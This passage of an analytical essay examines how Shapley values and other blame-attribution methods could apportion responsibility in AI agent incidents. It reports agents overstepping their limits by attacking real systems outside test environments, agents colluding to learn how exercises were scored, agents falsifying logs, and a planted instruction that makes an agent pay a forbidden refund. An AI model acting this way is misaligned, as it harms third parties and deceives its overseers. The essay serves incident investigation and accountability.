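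Pothuru and colleagues didn't test Shapley values, but we can easily work out what Shah's version would do in a simple case. In that version, a coalition is the set of steps that stay as recorded, and the agent redoes the others. Suppose the fault is in the second of two searches. The answer is wrong whenever the second search stays as recorded, regardless of the first, so the second search gets all of the attribution.

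Now suppose a fault in the first search always leads the agent to a useless second search. Keeping only the faulty first result spoils the answer because the agent repeats the useless search, and keeping only the useless search spoils it too. This is an OR case, so each search gets half of the blame, although the second was only a consequence of the first. An investigator who wants to identify the original fault would have to treat the two searches as a chain, for example by always adding the first before the second, so that the first gets all the blame.

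The accuracy figures are rough because some groups are small. The researchers also hadn't yet done a control that continued each run without a fault, so they couldn't rule out that some of the failures would have occurred anyway.

#### Checking the rerun itself

A rerun from the middle of an incident is useful only if the restored system behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed program whose tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times. The five copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run for 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

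The saved state omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Restoring that position removed every difference. The differences didn't change the final outcome in this test, so comparing outcomes would also have missed them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no rerun-based attribution method with a reported measure of how well its restored runs matched the originals. An investigator can check the match by rerunning the incident with nothing changed and comparing each step with the trace.

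### Methods that look for a repair

*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) groups attribution methods by whether they compare patterns in successful and failed runs, ask a language model, train a model for the task, or change something and observe the result. *DeFA* (2026) works mainly from the trace, mapping how events depend on each other and following errors through those dependencies. The closest competitors to Shapley values are in the last group. They also rerun the agent, but to find a change that works rather than to divide up the outcome.

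*CausalFlow* has a language model propose three small corrections for each step and then recomputes the later steps. A step scores 1 if any correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. The corrections repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). For the two web-search benchmarks, the agent was not rerun, and another model predicted the result. Bonagiri and colleagues checked samples of these repairs by hand and found 86 to 91% valid.

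The correct answer was also in the prompt that requested the corrections. Without the answer, the repair rate fell by 21 percentage points on one web-search benchmark and 6 on the other. This reliance on the answer matters less in an audit, because the investigator usually knows what the agent should have done.

The scores in *CausalFlow* have the same weakness as leave-one-out scores. If either of two mistakes alone would cause the failure, both steps score 0 unless correcting one happens to compensate for the other.

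*DoVer* divides a long run at the points where the agents made a new plan and proposes a suspected cause of the failure in each part. It then edits the plan or an instruction and reruns the agents from that point. The edits turned 18 to 28% of failures into successes on two sets of general tasks and 49% on a third dataset. They also confirmed or refuted 30 to 60% of the proposed explanations. Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each repair the same failure, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the edited step was the only cause, or even a mistake.

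A rerun can also succeed by luck, or because any interruption makes the agent reconsider. REFLECT, another method from 2026, inserts a message with a proposed repair into the recorded conversation and reruns the agent. It also tests a placebo message and a repair at the wrong step, according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp. If those work as often as the proposed repair, REFLECT hasn't identified the cause. An audit using Shapley values could include similar controls, such as a harmless component that should get a share of about zero.

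#### Revealing the trace piece by piece

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, avoid rerunning the agent. They show the model its own trace one component at a time and measure how probable it finds the action it eventually took:

gain of component i = log P(action | components 1 to i) − log P(action | components 1 to i − 1)

In one example, a customer asks about a late delivery and the agent issues a refund that nobody requested. The method traces the refund to a stored memory that earlier refunds had received high ratings.

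Each gain is a component's marginal contribution when components are added in chronological order. A trace with 20 components takes about 20 scoring passes. With any single order, however, the first of two duplicates gets nearly all the credit, and the later component gets all the credit for a joint effect.

Within a component that has a large gain, Qian and colleagues score each sentence by adding two numbers. One is the fall in log-probability when they remove the sentence, and the other is the log-probability with the sentence alone minus that with the full context. The full context cancels out, which leaves a simple comparison:

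score of sentence s = log P(action | s alone) − log P(action | everything except s)

This method handles duplicates better than leave-one-out. If either of two identical sentences is enough to cause the action, each scores about zero. An irrelevant sentence scores very negative, because the action remains likely when that sentence is removed but becomes unlikely when it is the only one kept. The scores can rank sentences, but they don't add up to the total effect. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities. Qian and colleagues built their test cases from only nine runs, eight of which they designed themselves.

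### When is a minimal repair enough?

An investigator who only needs to know what to change can look for a minimal repair instead of computing exact Shapley values. With 20 components, this means testing 20 single repairs and 190 pairs, or 1,350 combinations in total if sets of three are included. Exact Shapley values would require testing more than a million coalitions.

With a language model, each set needs several reruns. If the harm doesn't occur in any of 20 reruns, the investigator can be 95% confident that it occurs less than about 14% of the time. Testing every repair to a single component this way takes 400 reruns. Adding all the pairs brings the total to 4,200, and adding sets of three brings it to 27,000, almost as many as the 28,000 that permutation sampling needs to estimate every share to within 0.1. Finding a repair therefore takes far fewer reruns than permutation sampling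 only if the repair is small or the investigator has a good idea of where to look. An ineffective repair can also pass 20 reruns by luck, so the investigator should test the chosen repair again.

The investigator also has to decide how much harm is acceptable. In the refund example, cleaning up the document alone lowers the refund rate from 90% to 10%. If 10% is acceptable, cleaning up the document is the minimal repair. If the rate has to be zero, the minimal repair is to fix both the document and the prompt. The repaired agent must still be able to do its job. A rule against all refunds would prevent the forbidden ones, but it would also stop the agent from issuing legitimate ones.

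A single minimal repair can leave out components that mattered. In the $28 episode, the search stops at either the lost message or the reordering and misses the other. In the refund example, the tool output is in neither repair, although it raised the refund rate from 0.7 to 0.9. Shapley values include all of these contributions, which makes them worth the extra reruns when several companies must divide a loss, or when an operator wants to rank many small contributors and can't repair them all.

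Listing every minimal repair recovers some of this information with less computation. The $28 episode has two minimal repairs, each involving one message, so either repair would have worked. An overdetermined episode with the same loss and the same Shapley shares has only one minimal repair, which involves both messages.

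## Does a Shapley share measure responsibility?

In the refund example, the planted instruction's share is 0.50 of the total 0.9, or 56%. The share measures only the instruction's average effect on the probability of a refund, so it doesn't follow that the attacker is 56% responsible for the refund or owes 56% of the loss. The share also doesn't show whether the instruction caused this particular refund. The agent may have decided to pay before it opened the document, an employee may have pasted the text in by mistake, and the shop may have to bear the whole loss because nobody can find the attacker.

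### Actual causes

Lawyers often start with the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Leave-one-out is a numerical version of this test, and both fail when either of two causes would have been enough. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, use a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that lets the investigator change other facts before applying the test. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

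- The event and the outcome both happened.
- There is some change to other facts under which the outcome depends on the event. With that change in place, the event must still produce the outcome even if we reset any of the intermediate steps to what really happened.
- No smaller part of the event meets the second condition by itself.

In their example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's throw was just as accurate and would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw is a cause because, if Billy doesn't throw, whether the bottle shatters depends on her throw. Billy's throw is not a cause, even though his rock would have hit the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown. His rock never actually hit it, and when that step is reset to what actually happened, the bottle stays whole.

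When either of two inputs would have been enough to produce an outcome, the Shapley formula gives each a share of 1/2. Suppose two retrieved documents carry the same planted instruction to pay a refund, and the agent pays after reading the first and never opens the second. Each document gets 1/2, although only the first caused the refund. An investigator can learn this from the trace, but not from the shares.

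### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern also turn the definition into a number:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. An event that is not a cause has a degree of zero.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five others would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive. In the Shapley shares below, an absent voter counts as voting for the other candidate.

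| Result | Degree of responsibility of each winning voter | Shapley share of each winning voter |
|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 |

In the close election, the degrees add up to 6, so they can't be shares of a whole. A degree of 1 means the voter alone could have changed the result. The same voter's Shapley share of 1/6 looks minor because five others could also have changed the result.

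The degree also depends less on how the investigator lists the components. If a refund needs both a loose prompt and a planted document, the prompt's degree is 1 and its Shapley share is 1/2. The share falls to 1/3 if the investigator splits the document into two necessary passages and rises to 2/3 if the investigator counts two copies of it, but the degree stays at 1.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected before acting. In a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10. A doctor who didn't know about a drug's side effects may have no blame for a patient's death, unless a court decides that the doctor should have known. A company whose agent obeyed a planted instruction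 could face the same argument, and reruns of the agent don't show what anyone knew.

### Dividing a group's blame

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives the best defence of Shapley values as a rule for blame. In its example, 100 fishermen share a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more fishermen overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each can say that holding back would have changed nothing. Each fisherman judged individually therefore has almost no blame, even though together they killed the fish.

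Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with groups:

blame of a group = (how far it could have lowered the probability of the harm) × (N − extra cost of doing so) / N

N determines how much the cost matters, and the group is judged by the option that gives the highest result. Even the whole group has little blame if the fishermen share no language and can't coordinate, but it has a lot if they could easily have agreed on fines.

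The Shapley formula then divides the whole group's blame among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern argue that the members' shares should add up to the group's blame, that the shares shouldn't depend on people's names, and that someone who adds more to the blame of every group should get a larger share. By Young's theorem, only the Shapley value meets these conditions. Friedenberg and Halpern defend the conditions for blame specifically, whereas Shapley's original argument was about dividing a surplus.

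Including costs can greatly change the results. Suppose different parties control the prompt, the documents and the tool in the refund example, and each could have supplied a clean version.

| Party in control of | Blame if all repairs are free | Blame if cleaning the document costs half of N |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Document | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Tool | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.70 |

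The result is the same as the ordinary shares when repairs are free. With the costly repair, the party that controls the document no longer has the most blame, even though the document affected the agent just as much. Reporting only the ordinary shares in an audit therefore amounts to assuming that every repair is free.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the idea to agents that act under uncertainty. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Had they braked, the first car would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time. The value of a coalition is the probability of a crash when its members behave as they did and everyone else does whatever makes a crash least likely. That value is 1 for both cars, 0.6 for the first alone, 0.2 for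 the second alone and 0.12 for neither. The first car's share is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because the first had the better chance of stopping. The remaining 0.12 is the probability of a crash even if both had braked, and neither car is blamed for it.

Mu and Najib prove that these shares satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the null player condition. Contrary to their claim, an agent's responsibility can fall when the outcome becomes broader, even if the broader outcome was avoidable. Suppose two agents both make an error that each could have avoided. For the outcome "both agents make an error", each gets 1/2. For the broader outcome "the second agent makes an error", the first agent gets nothing. An investigator can therefore reduce someone's blame by widening the definition of the harm. Their proof relies on the false assumption that a Shapley share can't fall if the value of every coalition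 stays the same or rises.

### Dividing damages in court

*Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) applies the formula to harms for which the but-for test identifies no individual as a cause. In one standard legal example, two campers leave their fires burning, and the fires merge and destroy a lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone. In another, three people lean on a parked car and destroy it, though no single person's push is necessary or sufficient to do so.

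The legal scholar Richard Wright developed an alternative, the NESS test, which asks whether an act was a necessary element of some sufficient set of acts. Everyone in both examples meets this test. The Shapley value is consistent with it and adds a number, 1/2 for each camper and 1/3 for each person at the car. Ferey and Dehez suggest using these numbers when one wrongdoer has already paid the victim in full and wants the others to contribute, so the shares affect only what the wrongdoers owe each other.

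Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, consider harms that build on each other. Suppose a driver injures a pedestrian, causing damage of 40, and a surgeon's mistake at the hospital adds 60. The surgeon would have caused no damage without the accident, so the ordinary Shapley value splits the additional 60 equally, and the driver pays 70 and the surgeon 30.

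The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, which sets out principles of US injury law, divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility. Ferey and Dehez show that a weighted Shapley value divides them the same way. In the example, causation assigns the first 40 to the driver, and weights for fault divide the other 60. If the surgeon's fault has three times the weight of the driver's, the surgeon pays 45 and the driver 55.

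Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to Share Joint Liability*, call a judgment acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it. The surgeon could object to paying more than 60, because the driver would have caused the other 40 anyway. Weighted Shapley values always give acceptable judgments, and any acceptable judgment corresponds to some set of weights. A court that orders the surgeon to pay 55 and the driver 45 has implicitly treated the surgeon as three times as much at fault as the driver.

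Weights let an audit distinguish an attacker from a careless employee, which the symmetry axiom rules out. Giving the planted instruction three times the weight of the other components raises its share of the refund from 0.50 to 0.65 and lowers the prompt's from 0.30 to 0.20. But rerunning the agent can't measure fault, so the weights have to come from a court, a contract or an agreement between the parties.

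### Do the axioms suit blame?

*Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) argues that a suitably defined Shapley value is the single best way for members of a price-fixing cartel to divide the compensation they owe. This is convincing only to someone who accepts the Shapley axioms. Friedenberg and Halpern mention an objection to the efficiency axiom by the philosopher Cooper, who argued in 1968 that a group's responsibility can't always be divided among its members. For example, a stew's flavour depends on how its ingredients combine, and no ingredient accounts for a fixed part of it. A court that has to divide compensation can't leave responsibility undivided, but an audit can report that two components caused the harm together without splitting their joint effect between them.

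In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) want a rule under which an agent never gets more blame for choosing a better action, given what the other agents are doing. They prove that no such rule can also satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the null player condition.

Suppose one agent writes reports and another reviews them, and the team's results have these scores out of 10:

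| | Reviewer trusts the writer | Reviewer checks everything |
|---|---|---|
| Careless writer | 5 | 6 |
| Careful writer | 10 | 7 |

This method can give a reviewer three times as much blame for making the better choice. It defines an agent's blame as the improvement the agent could have made, averaged over whether the other agent has improved first. Here the writer is careless, so the reviewer does better to check, which scores 6, than to trust the writer, which scores 5. If the writer became careful, checking would score 7 and trusting would score 10. A reviewer who checks could therefore gain nothing by switching while the writer is careless, but 3 points once the writer is careful, so the blame is 1.5. A reviewer who trusts the writer could gain 1 point by switching while the writer is careless and nothing once the writer is careful, so the blame is 0.5.

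Using a fixed clean version, as in the refund example, doesn't solve this. If the clean version of the reviewer checks, the trusting reviewer's blame becomes −1, and the reviewer who checks gets zero. A company that rewarded its agents or staff by these numbers would discourage checking.

Triantafyllou and colleagues compare the Shapley value with several other methods of assigning blame. Marginal contribution is the same as leave-one-out. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much total blame as possible without giving any group more than that group could have prevented. Average participation, which they propose, splits what each possible group could have prevented among the members who matter, then averages over all groups.

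In one of their tests, four agents all make the same wrong choice, and the number who would have to choose differently to prevent the harm varies from one to four. The formulas give these totals, as multiples of the harm. The last row applies Chockler and Halpern's formula to the same case.

| Rule | One must change | Two must change | Three must change | All four must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
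| Shapley | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal contribution | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average participation | 1 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Degree of responsibility | 4 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |

Only the Shapley value always assigns exactly the whole harm, which is a strong reason to use it for dividing a bill. But, as in the AND and OR cases, the shares don't show how many agents had to change. They are 1/4 each in every column, while each agent's degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/4 as that number rises. Average participation never assigns more than the total and satisfies a weaker version of the requirement about better actions, but it leaves most of the harm unassigned when several agents must change together.

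Triantafyllou and colleagues also simulated cases where investigators don't know exactly how an agent behaves. Calculating Shapley values from a best estimate of its behaviour typically gave an agent too much blame, and the error grew with the uncertainty. They suggest giving each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence, following William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. An auditor could similarly quote the lower end of a share's margin of error when the share will count against someone.

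#### Shares as explanations

Even an accurate share may not answer the question people are asking. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites research showing that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. A manager might ask why the agent paid this refund when it refused a similar one yesterday. A share averages over many comparisons, most of which the manager did not ask about.

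A Shapley share also doesn't show what to change. In one of their examples, a person's score is highest when a certain input is 1, which it already is. The input's Shapley value is large and positive, which might suggest raising the input further, but any change to it would lower the score.

Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood Shapley-based explanations and still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use. In another case, project managers judged a model useful because the inputs it ranked highest matched their expectations. Readers of an audit could make the same mistakes, especially if the largest share goes to the party they already suspected.

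### When an irrelevant input gets the credit

Some critics argue that Shapley values can be wrong about whether an input matters at all. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the output is always 1. If the first input is 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on the second.

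Suppose both inputs are 1. The first input alone guarantees the output, so changing the second would make no difference. Let v(S) be the average output when only the inputs in S are known. The average is 0.75 when neither input is known, 1 when only the first is known, 1.25 when only the second is known, and 1 when both are known. The first input raises the average by 0.25 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.25 if it is added second, so its share is zero. But the second input's share is 0.25. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can also outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.

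*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) trace these faults to the value function, not to the averaging. Létoffé and colleagues replace it with one that equals 1 if the inputs in S guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. The same Shapley formula then gives the first input 1 and the second 0. In practice, the choice of value function can change the rankings a lot. Rankings from their software and from the SHAP tool had an average similarity that ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across ten standard datasets, where 1 means identical.

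Using a clean version instead of an average doesn't remove the problem. If both inputs are 0 in the clean case, the first gets a share of 0.5 and the second gets 1. But the example depends on an input that raises the output in some combinations and lowers it in others. If v is the probability of harm and no component ever lowers it, a component gets a share of zero only when it never changes v.

An investigator needs to look for components that can both cause and prevent harm, because the two effects can cancel out in a Shapley share. Suppose a tool output raises the refund rate by 0.3 on its own and lowers it by 0.3 when a certain document is present. If these are the only two components, the tool output's share is zero, even though it changes the refund rate by 0.3 in both cases. Publishing the marginal contributions next to the shares would show both effects.

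### The model and the missing safeguards

A planted instruction is dangerous only if the model follows it. In the refund example, the model is not on the list of components, so its inputs receive the whole 0.9. Sharma found the same problem with lost messages, but here the missing component is the agent's own disposition.

The investigator can add the model to the list by choosing another model as its clean version. Suppose the replacement ignores instructions in documents but otherwise behaves in the same way. The planted document then has no effect when the replacement is in use, and the shares change:

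| Component | Model not listed | Model listed |
|---|---|---|
| Loose prompt | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Planted instruction | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Tool output | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Model | – | 0.30 |

The model's developer now has as large a share as the attacker. In practice, a replacement model will differ from the original in many ways, and the model's share will include the effects of all of them. The closest available replacement may be a later version from the same developer that better resists planted instructions.

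Another option is to follow Sharma and assess the agent only after repairing everything else. In the refund example, this would assign nothing to the model, because the agent never pays a forbidden refund when its inputs are clean. Replacing the model first would lower the refund rate from 0.9 to 0.1 and assign 0.8 to the model. A developer would prefer Sharma's order, and a company using the model would prefer the reverse.

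The shares also depend on which missing safeguards the investigator lists as components. Suppose the shop had no human approval step, and such a step would have stopped every forbidden refund. If the investigator lists its absence, it gets 0.35, more than the planted instruction's 0.30. If the payment provider could also have blocked the refund and the investigator lists that too, the two missing safeguards get 0.25 each, and the planted instruction's share falls to 0.22. The investigator could go on to add the bank, the software supplier and anyone else who might have intervened. Reruns can confirm that each safeguard would have worked, but not that anyone had a duty to provide it.

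That duty comes from a law, a contract or the company's own policy, and it affects the ordinary shares only through the choice of components and their clean versions. Using a strict prompt as the clean version assumes that the shop should have set a limit on refunds. If the payment provider had agreed to screen for forbidden refunds, its missing check belongs on the list of components. If it had only agreed to transfer the money, the missing check is part of the background and gets no share.

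## Could investigators of real agent incidents use it?

In 2026, two teams investigated AI agents that had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. One was a developer that could rerun its own models as often as it liked. The other was three outsiders who had six days at another developer's offices and couldn't run the main model. Neither team describes using Shapley values, but the first team's experiments are similar enough to a Shapley calculation to show what one would require.

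### Rerunning the models with edited evidence

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents with Claude models. In each, a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text as an exercise. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and an internal research model broke into a stranger's system after its own target had shut down. The fourth incident, with an early version of Opus 4.6, was discovered later and got a much shorter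 review.

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and read the evidence in a biased way. It based this conclusion partly on reruns, in which investigators cut a transcript at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen or written, and let it continue for one or more turns. In the longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the tool outputs. A language model then judged whether the agent had taken the harmful action.

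| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Clearer signs that the internet is real | Acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, as without the edit |
| Mythos 5, same plan | A direct statement that the host is live on the public internet | Never used the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of continuations |
| Mythos 5, near harmful actions | A reminder of which systems are in scope | Stopped in 90% if the reminder came last, 40% if it came three turns earlier, 0% without it |
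| Internal model, after recognising a real company | A sentence added to its reasoning | Stopped in 100% if the sentence called the situation real, 14% if neutral, 0% if it called the internet simulated, 5.5% without it |
| Opus 4.7, attacking the real company | A record showing an established business | Engaged the target in 67%, compared with 69% without the edit |
| Opus 4.7, same attack | A banner forbidding access, or a note from the operator | Engaged the target in 23% with the banner, 0% with the note |

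Each row shows the result of changing one thing, as in leave-one-out. Only the change in the second row made Mythos 5 stand down. Given weaker evidence, the model acknowledged in 88% of continuations that the target might be real, up from about 11%, but it went ahead just as often.

The scores also depend heavily on the clean version. The ambiguous evidence scores about zero if the investigator replaces it with stronger hints, but accounts for the whole rate of harm by the original route if the investigator replaces it with an unmistakable statement. The missing prohibition in the Opus 4.7 incident scores 0.46 with the banner as the clean version and 0.69 with the operator's note.

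Anthropic doesn't state how many continuations most of these rates come from. The Opus 4.7 rates are all multiples of 1/48, which suggests 48 continuations per version. If so, the fall from 69% to 23% is much too large to be due to chance. The finding that the business record had no effect is weaker, because with so few continuations a real reduction of 20 percentage points could have gone undetected.

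The neutral sentence in the fourth row, which serves as a control, raised the stopping rate from 5.5% to 14%, so some of the effect of any added sentence may come from interrupting the model's reasoning.

#### A small Shapley calculation from the published rates

The figures for the scope reminder are almost enough for a game with two components. The components are the lack of a reminder and three turns of the model's own work after the point where the reminder could have gone. Mythos 5 carried on 10% of the time with a reminder and no further work, and 60% of the time with a reminder followed by three turns of work. Without a reminder it always carried on, and we can assume this was true with or without the three turns.

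The shares are then:

missing reminder = ½ × [(1 − 0.1) + (1 − 0.6)] = 0.65

further work = ½ × [(0.6 − 0.1) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

Leave-one-out gives the missing reminder a share of 0.4 and the model's further work a share of 0. The original run had no reminder for that work to override, so removing the work changes nothing. Anthropic found this "momentum effect" by moving the reminder around, which amounts to testing two components together. The published rates are all multiples of 5%, so each version may have had only 20 continuations. Each share would then have a margin of error of about 0.13.

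#### From single turns to whole runs and training

Short continuations start from a transcript in which the model has already misbehaved, so some of the harm in them may come from the model continuing that behaviour. The investigators therefore also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds, and ran models through it from the beginning. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful 82% of the time, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also took severely harmful actions only when they believed something about the situation was fake, which was true in this exercise.

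Anthropic had less success looking for a cause in training, and found no single root cause. Its training runs contained mild cases of biased reasoning, but these didn't become more common as training went on. The best lead came from comparing two versions of Mythos 5 that shared the first part of their training. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the released version averaged about 4.1 for biased reasoning. The other version, which was trained on more tasks that teach appropriate boundaries, averaged about 2.8.

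That comparison is also leave-one-out, but the component left out is part of the training. A Shapley calculation for training would need one training run per coalition, so three groups of training tasks would require eight versions of the model, which hardly anyone could afford if the model is large.

### Twelve hundred agents and a missing model

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the incident. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

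About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the exercises were scored.

Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the agents' message board. They traced messages back to the agents that had written and read them, and talked to nine OpenAI researchers. Nobody could read that much text in six days, so the investigators had AI assistants do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing. The assistants made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

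The resulting explanation is a chain of events. An estimated 30–40% of the exercises were impossible to solve as intended. Agents given these exercises looked for ways to cheat and found a software store that all the agents shared, where they noticed each other. Because so many agents were running at once, some with enough budget to last for days, they could organise large projects, and the attack grew out of one of these. This explanation is plausible and well documented, but it doesn't show how much each event contributed to the attack.

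Investigators could not feasibly calculate Shapley values for the whole incident. To test one coalition, they would have to run a large population of agents for several days, with a copy of Hugging Face to attack, and repeat this many times to estimate a rate.

The narrower question of why an agent joined the attack is more manageable. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it quickly. An investigator could restart one agent just before it first saw the board and vary whether its task was solvable, whether other agents were asking for help, and whether it expected a grader to read its transcript. These three factors give eight coalitions to test. The resulting shares would describe one agent's decision, so the investigator would have to repeat the calculation for a sample of agents.

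Leave-one-out could be misleading here. Another message board had appeared about five hours before the main one, and some agents also passed files through outside services. Removing the main board might therefore have changed little, even though most of the coordination happened there.

But nobody could have done even the narrow calculation at the time, because about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators couldn't query. OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. A substitute model might not carry out the attack, which would leave no attack to attribute. When Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack, none of its eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a variant it had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in scoring did in 38% of runs.

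### How many short continuations?

The runs in the Anthropic incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours each. At that length, the 28,000 reruns that guarantee an error below 0.1 for twenty components would take 32 to 109 years of agent time. Running many copies in parallel would shorten the wait, but every copy would need its own safe imitation of the internet.

Restarting the agent shortly before a decisive action takes far less compute than rerunning it from the beginning. The investigator sorts the components into three to five groups and defines v(S) as the probability that the agent takes that action within the next few turns. For Mythos 5, the action could be committing to the plan to publish the package. The groups could be the task prompt, the evidence about whether the internet was real, the model's own earlier reasoning, and the model version.

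With so few groups, the investigator can test every coalition. If each gets k continuations, the variance of a share is at most

1/(4k) × (2/n²) × Σ from s = 0 to n − 1 of 1/C(n − 1, s)

where n is the number of groups and C(n − 1, s) is the number of coalitions of size s that a given group can join. The bound is reached when every coalition leads to the harmful action half of the time. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance, which gives these totals:

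| Groups | Coalitions | Continuations for a margin of 0.10 | Continuations for a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 432 | 1,712 |
| 4 | 16 | 528 | 2,064 |
| 5 | 32 | 672 | 2,624 |

Going from three groups to five quadruples the number of coalitions but raises the total number of continuations by only about half, because each coalition then affects any one share less and so needs fewer continuations.

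The three main transcripts contain roughly 1,300 to 2,100 actions each, so an action took about 17 to 92 seconds. A continuation of five actions would therefore last about 1.5 to 8 minutes, and 528 continuations would take about 13 to 68 hours of agent time. Running 20 copies of the agent in parallel would reduce that to under four hours.

#### What the next action leaves out

Mythos 5 committed to its plan around action 70 but didn't publish the package until around action 1,400, after a long search for a way to register an account. Shapley shares for the early decision don't cover anything that happened between then and publication.

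The internal research model is a harder case. It recognised a real company and stopped, but when the investigators replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time if each set of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of including a stop, but the figure could stay close to 5.5% if the model tends to make the same decision each time. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, and short continuations can't show which.

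The Shapley values also depend on how investigators define the action. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of the five-turn continuations. In a separate one-turn test at the same point, with a different criterion, it proceeded about 77% of the time. The values for all the groups would add up to about 0.45 in the first case and 0.77 in the second, minus the rate when every group is clean.

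If the model that judges the continuations mislabels 5% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, every difference between two coalitions shrinks by a tenth, and so does every share, but the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if the model's error rate varies between coalitions, perhaps because the agent's reasoning sounds more innocent in some than in others.

### What the investigator needs

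Investigators first need a log they can trust. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications by agents in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined. Most transcripts were also missing a little activity, and none had times for individual actions. If a log contains a false tool output, the investigator will recreate a situation that never existed and calculate each input's share of the outcome from it.

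*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each outcome, with a summary of the agent's plan, its tool inputs and outputs, and cryptographic fingerprints of the evidence. Investigators can use the fingerprints to check whether someone changed the record after it was stored. The fingerprints don't help if the record was already false when it was written, so the agent must also be unable to tamper with the logging system.

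Finding the right logs can take a lot of work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. It later scanned about 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious.

Second, investigators need the same version of the model that was used in the incident, with the same settings. A developer may have good security reasons for withdrawing a dangerous model, but it could keep a restricted copy for investigators.

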